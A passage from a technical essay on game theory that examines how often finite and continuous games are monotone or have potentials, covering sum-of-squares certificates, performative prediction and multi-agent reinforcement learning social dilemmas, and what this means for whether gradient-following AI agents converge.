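A grid operator or a standards body can design a game to meet a convergence condition. If nobody designs the game, the condition holds only if the players' payoffs happen to satisfy it. For finite games, we can count how often this happens because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities.

### The zero diagonal

A player with m moves can be described by the probabilities of the first m − 1, since these determine the last. Each player's expected payoff is linear in those m − 1 probabilities, so every block of the game Jacobian that links a player's own probabilities is zero. As noted earlier, this rules out strict monotonicity. It also makes plain monotonicity very hard to satisfy.

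Suppose the symmetric part S has a non-zero entry s linking a probability of player 1 to a probability of player 2. Let v be the direction that changes the first probability by 1 and the second by t. Because the diagonal of S is zero, v·Sv is 2st, which is negative if t and s have opposite signs. A finite game is therefore monotone only if S is zero everywhere, and the product (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is then zero for every x and y. If all players randomise over all their moves at an equilibrium of such a game, gradient play has no tendency to approach it.

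Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2011) conclude in *Decompositions of two player games* that every two-player monotone game is zero-sum, apart from terms that a player cannot influence. They also give tests that use only the payoff table. A game is monotone exactly when the sum of the two payoffs can be written as a number that depends only on player 1's move plus a number that depends only on player 2's. It has an exact potential when the difference between the payoffs can be written this way.

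*Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games* (Hynd, 2022) gives a test for whether a game with any number of players is monotone, which works by comparing pairs of joint moves. With ten players and two moves each, a computer can easily check all 523,776 pairs. Being zero-sum is not enough to make a game monotone when there are more than two players because, as Letcher and colleagues point out, any game becomes zero-sum if we add a bystander who receives minus the total payoff.

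### Games with two moves each

Let p and q be the probabilities that the players choose their first moves. Then

u_1 = A·pq + terms linear in p or q, and u_2 = B·pq + terms linear in p or q.

A is player 1's payoff when both players use their first move, plus its payoff when both use their second, minus its payoffs in the other two cases. B is the same combination for player 2. The Jacobian has zeros on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries −A and −B. With player weights r_1 and r_2, the game is monotone if r_1A + r_2B = 0 and has a weighted potential if r_1A = r_2B. Positive weights can therefore make the game monotone when A and B have opposite signs, and give it a weighted potential when A and B have the same sign.

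The table covers four familiar games. In matching pennies, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. In the stag hunt, a player who hunts hare always gets 3, while a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. In chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

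| Game | A and B | Structure | Gradient play with small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 4 and −4 | Monotone | Never settles unless it starts at equilibrium |
| Stag hunt | 4 and 4 | Potential | Usually both hunt stag or both hunt hare, depending on the start |
| Chicken | −3 and −3 | Potential | One driver swerves, unless both start with the same probability |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 and −1 | Potential | Both defect |

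The prisoner's dilemma is not monotone under any weighting of the players, but gradient play still converges to mutual defection from every starting point. If players 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities p and q, player 1's expected payoff is p(1 + q) lower than it would be from defecting, so reducing p always raises it. The same holds for player 2. With a step size of 0.1, players who start by always cooperating are always defecting after seven rounds. If we lower the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 4, A and B become zero and the game is monotone, but play still converges to mutual defection.

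Suppose we draw all eight payoffs independently from one continuous distribution. A and B then have opposite signs in half of games, and these are the games that are monotone for some weights. Gradient play with small steps converges from almost every start if the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. One game in eight has no such equilibrium, and all of these games are in the monotone half.

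### A third move

If one player has m moves and the other has n, each player has (m − 1)(n − 1) numbers like A, one for each pair of moves that includes neither player's last move. For the game to be monotone with some weights, player 2's numbers must all equal player 1's multiplied by a single negative constant. For it to have a weighted potential, the constant must be positive. Either way, the numbers must satisfy (m − 1)(n − 1) − 1 equations.

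When two players have two moves each, there is no equation to satisfy. Giving one player a third move introduces one equation, which a game with randomly drawn payoffs satisfies with probability zero. With ten moves each, there are 80 equations. The number also grows with the number of players. By Hwang and Rey-Bellet's count, an exact potential for ten players with two moves each requires 4,097 equations, and weighting the players' payoffs can remove at most nine of them.

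Real payoffs are not random draws. If two players divide a fixed prize, the rules make their payoffs sum to a constant, however many moves each player has. The count shows only that someone claiming such structure needs a reason for it.

More games are monotone if all players belong to one large population and use the same probabilities, because monotonicity then has to hold only for changes that everybody makes together, as in the Lasry–Lions condition. Chicken becomes strictly monotone. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that rock-paper-scissors does too if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts. Because these conditions are inequalities, games with random payoffs can satisfy them. With independent, normally distributed payoffs, the strict condition holds in 50 percent of games with two moves, about 15 percent with three and 2.5 percent with four.

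### Continuous actions

Strong monotonicity also depends on inequalities, so it is less rare when players choose prices or quantities and have curved payoffs. Suppose each of N players chooses one number, each player's payoff has curvature 1 in that player's own choice, and the cross-effects between players are independent draws with mean zero and standard deviation s. By random matrix theory, when N is large, the smallest eigenvalue of S is near 1 − s√(2N), and the smallest real part of any eigenvalue of J is near 1 − s√N.

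With s = 0.1, the typical game is therefore strongly monotone with up to about 50 players, and gradient play with small steps converges with up to about 100. Between about 50 and 100 players, play converges even though the game is not monotone under equal weights. The weak-coupling test covers only ten players when cross-effects can be as large as 0.1.

### Several equilibria

As shown earlier, the equilibria of a monotone game with separate action sets form a convex set, with or without Rosen's weights. This gives a quick test that needs no derivatives: if some point between two equilibria is not an equilibrium, the game is not monotone for any weights.

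In a monotone game, any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. Conventions fail this condition. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, as is everyone driving on the right, but 70 percent driving on the left and 30 percent on the right is not. Bargaining often fails it too. If two players each demand 40 or 60 of a total of 100, and get nothing when their demands exceed the total, there are two isolated equilibria without randomising, as in chicken. One player gets 60 and the other gets 40, and either player can be the one who gets more.

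A game with one equilibrium can have several when it is repeated. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma above indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9, and each chooses between always defecting and a grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Two grim players earn 30 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When a defector plays a grim player, the defector earns 14 and the grim player earns 9. A and B are now both 17 instead of −1, so the dilemma has become a stag hunt with two isolated equilibria.

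The two-strategy version still has a potential, but adding a third strategy, always cooperating, removes it. For a symmetric game to have a potential, Hwang and Rey-Bellet's test requires a certain combination of six payoffs to be zero, and here it is 45. Since the players are interchangeable, weighting them unequally doesn't produce a potential either. The three-strategy game is therefore neither monotone nor a potential game.

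Passing the test proves nothing. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium and is not monotone.

### Certificates of monotonicity

Checking whether a game with polynomial payoffs is monotone is NP-hard, and Leon and colleagues show that it remains NP-hard even when payoffs have degree three in a player's own action. A one-player game is monotone exactly when its payoff is concave, so the check is at least as hard as checking whether a polynomial is concave.

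Certificates get round this difficulty. A game is monotone if v·J(x)v is never negative for any allowed x and any v of length 1. This expression is a polynomial in x and v, so it cannot be negative if we can write it as a sum of squares. In the quartic game from the section on Rosen's condition, the polynomial is 3x²v_1² + 3y²v_2², which is already a sum of squares. When the action sets are constrained, the sum may also include squares multiplied by functions that are non-negative on those sets.

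A computer can search for such a formula by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Each level of the search allows polynomials of higher degree and returns a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of S. A positive bound also gives a valid strong monotonicity constant μ. Leon and colleagues prove that almost every monotone polynomial game has a certificate at some finite level, but the search at that level may be too large to run.

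The simplest example is a forgetful driver who passes two identical exits and must take each one with the same probability. Taking the first exit earns 0, taking the second earns 4, and passing both earns 1. If the driver continues with probability x at each exit, the expected payoff is 4x − 3x². The second level of the search gives a bound of about 6, matching the exact curvature.

Another example is a zero-sum game with no equilibrium. Player 1 chooses x_1 and x_2, player 2 chooses y, and all three are probabilities. Player 1's payoff is

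10x_1x_2 + 2x_1y + 2x_2y − 6x_1 − 6x_2 − 2y + 1.

The term 10x_1x_2 makes the payoff non-concave in player 1's own choices. Leon and colleagues also compute the nearest game with a certificate, measuring distance by the largest change in any coefficient. In this example, they require the new game to stay zero-sum and use the same terms as the original. The distance is 10 because the coefficient of x_1x_2 has to change from 10 to 0.

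The computed nearest game also changes every other coefficient by 10, which does not increase its distance from the original under this measure. Deleting only 10x_1x_2 gives a game that is just as close and much less altered. Both versions have an equilibrium at x_1 = x_2 = 0 and y = 1, but player 1's payoff there is −1 after the deletion and −21 in the computed game. In the original game, player 1 could gain 2 by moving from this point to x_1 = x_2 = 1. An equilibrium of the nearest monotone game may therefore be a poor guide to the original game.

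Size is a further limit. On a laptop, a degree-four game with two players took about 0.05 seconds and a degree-eight game with four free variables took about 38 seconds. Leon and colleagues quote an estimate that problems of degree four or six are practical only up to roughly a dozen variables, and agents built from neural networks have far more parameters.

### Which AI agents follow gradients

The theorems assume that players follow their own payoff gradients while they interact, which many AI agents do not do. In ordinary use, a language model's weights stay fixed during a negotiation, so it takes no gradient steps, although its behaviour can change as the conversation grows. Its developer may later train it on records of many such conversations, and gradient play could then describe the slower interaction between developers' training runs.

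Other agents follow a different gradient. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied agents that each trained their own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each move. The network's gradient steps reduce the error in these estimates and do not directly follow the slope of the agent's payoff with respect to its own policy.

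Models that companies retrain on fresh data are closer to gradient play. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies learners whose choices change one another's data. Ride-share platforms, for example, forecast demand to set prices, but each platform's demand depends on every platform's prices. The slope of a learner's payoff then has two parts. Ordinary retraining uses the part that treats the data as fixed and omits the part that measures how the learner's own choice shifts the data.

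Retraining can therefore converge to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Narang and colleagues call it performatively stable, meaning that no learner would change its choice if the data stayed as they are. They prove convergence using a constant

ρ = √(Σ_i (β_iγ_i/α)²).

α is the strong monotonicity constant of the game with the data fixed, β_i measures how strongly learner i's gradient responds to its data, and γ_i measures how strongly those data respond to everyone's choices. If ρ < 1, complete retraining in each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ρ. For single gradient steps, the proof uses a specific step size and requires ρ to be below about 0.29.

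In one example, two firms sell the same product. Firm i produces x_i units at a cost of 2x_i², and the price is 10 minus total output. In each round, both firms see the previous round's price and choose the best output for it, ignoring their own effect on the price. Here ρ = 1/2, and the firms converge to an output of 1.67 units and a profit of 5.56 each. At the Nash equilibrium, each would produce 1.43 units and earn 6.12.

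If the cost is x_i² instead, ρ = 1 and firms that start at zero alternate forever between producing nothing and producing 5 each. The market game is strongly monotone with either cost, but this doesn't guarantee convergence here because the firms are not using gradient play. Small steps along the same incomplete gradient do converge, although ρ is far above the limit in the proof.

Narang and colleagues also give conditions, which they describe as "necessarily quite restrictive", under which the full game is strongly monotone, so that learners who account for their influence on the data can find the Nash equilibrium. Even if each learner's loss is strongly convex for fixed data, the game can fail to be monotone when the data depend on the learners' decisions.

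### Evidence from social dilemmas

Agents trained together by policy gradient fit the theory best. *SocialJax* (2025) reports results for several methods on a suite of tasks in which agents share a resource or contribute to a public good. One method is independent proximal policy optimisation, in which each agent follows an estimated gradient of its own reward but limits how far its policy can change in each update. In some runs, the agents share network parameters, so they don't control separate variables as the theorems require. In others, they receive a common reward, which makes the task a potential game even if their original rewards conflicted.

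Researchers who build such tasks usually check whether they are social dilemmas by drawing a Schelling diagram, which plots the average reward of a cooperator and of a defector against the number of other agents who cooperate. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) explains that cooperative and defecting policies can't be worked out analytically in games this complex, so the researchers changed the environment to force each behaviour. In an apple-harvesting game, for example, they stopped some agents from picking where apples were scarce, and then trained agents in the altered game.

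A Schelling diagram cannot tell us whether the full task has a potential. Let R_c(l + 1) be a cooperator's reward and R_d(l) a defector's when l others cooperate. If these are the only two policies and the agents are interchangeable, the game always has an exact potential. With k cooperators, it is

P(k) = Σ (R_c(l + 1) − R_d(l)), summed over l from 0 to k − 1.

When l other agents cooperate, an agent that switches from defection to cooperation changes both its own reward and the potential P by R_c(l + 1) − R_d(l). This potential exists because all policies have been reduced to two. It may disappear when agents can choose other policies, as it did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

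The diagrams do give some evidence about monotonicity. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses them to sort four tasks into prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games, which have the structure of chicken. In the two-player, two-policy versions of these games, A and B are equal, so the game is monotone only if both are zero. That is impossible in stag hunts and snowdrift games, and in prisoner's dilemmas it requires an exact balance between payoffs. But researchers choose such tasks because they contain a dilemma, so they are not a representative sample of what AI agents will face.

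No one seems to have published a measurement of how often AI agents, including pricing software and language-model agents that interact repeatedly, are in games that satisfy any of the convergence conditions. To measure this, researchers would need to know each agent's payoffs, the variables it adjusts, and the rule it uses to adjust them. The counts above are only a substitute. They suggest that exact structure is rare in finite games with more than two moves unless the rules create it, and that strong monotonicity is plausible in continuous games where players affect one another weakly.

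### Convergence without the conditions

These conditions are sufficient for gradient play to converge but not necessary, so it may converge often even though they are rare. Nash equilibria can be found in the prisoner's dilemma and in the many potential games that are not monotone. Narang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that, generally speaking, finding Nash equilibria is possible only in monotone games.

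Randomness in the players' choices can also produce convergence. In *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games*, Gao and Pavel (2018) study exponential weights with scores in which old payoffs gradually lose weight. Each player divides its scores by a temperature ε, and a higher ε makes its choices more random. In continuous time, play converges in every monotone finite game, and in some non-monotone games if ε is high enough.

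The players converge to a logit equilibrium, where each favors the actions with higher payoffs given how the other plays, but still chooses partly at random. In the stag hunt above, there is only one such equilibrium at any temperature over 1, and play converges to it from every starting point because the players respond only weakly to their payoffs. At a temperature of 2, however, each player hunts stag about 28 percent of the time, which is far from every Nash equilibrium of the original game.

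### Choosing the game

Designers can also choose rewards that create the structure they need. *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for building a Markov potential game for self-driving cars. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows how to combine private reward terms for each car, such as a reward for keeping to its desired speed, with terms shared by each pair of cars, such as a collision penalty that is the same for both.

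The symmetry is a training choice, since a lorry and a bicycle do not suffer equal losses in a collision. The potential also requires that one car's actions do not change how the other cars move. As in the earlier routing example, a potential may not exist if cars respond to one another's positions, as they do in real traffic.

The regularizing penalty described earlier applies more generally. Leon and colleagues subtract ε|x_i|² from each player's payoff and use the smallest ε that gives the game a certificate as another measure of its distance from monotonicity. The penalty raises every eigenvalue of S by 2ε. In their game without an equilibrium, the smallest eigenvalue is −10, so the game needs ε = 5. That is half the size of the game's biggest coefficient, so the penalty changes the game considerably.
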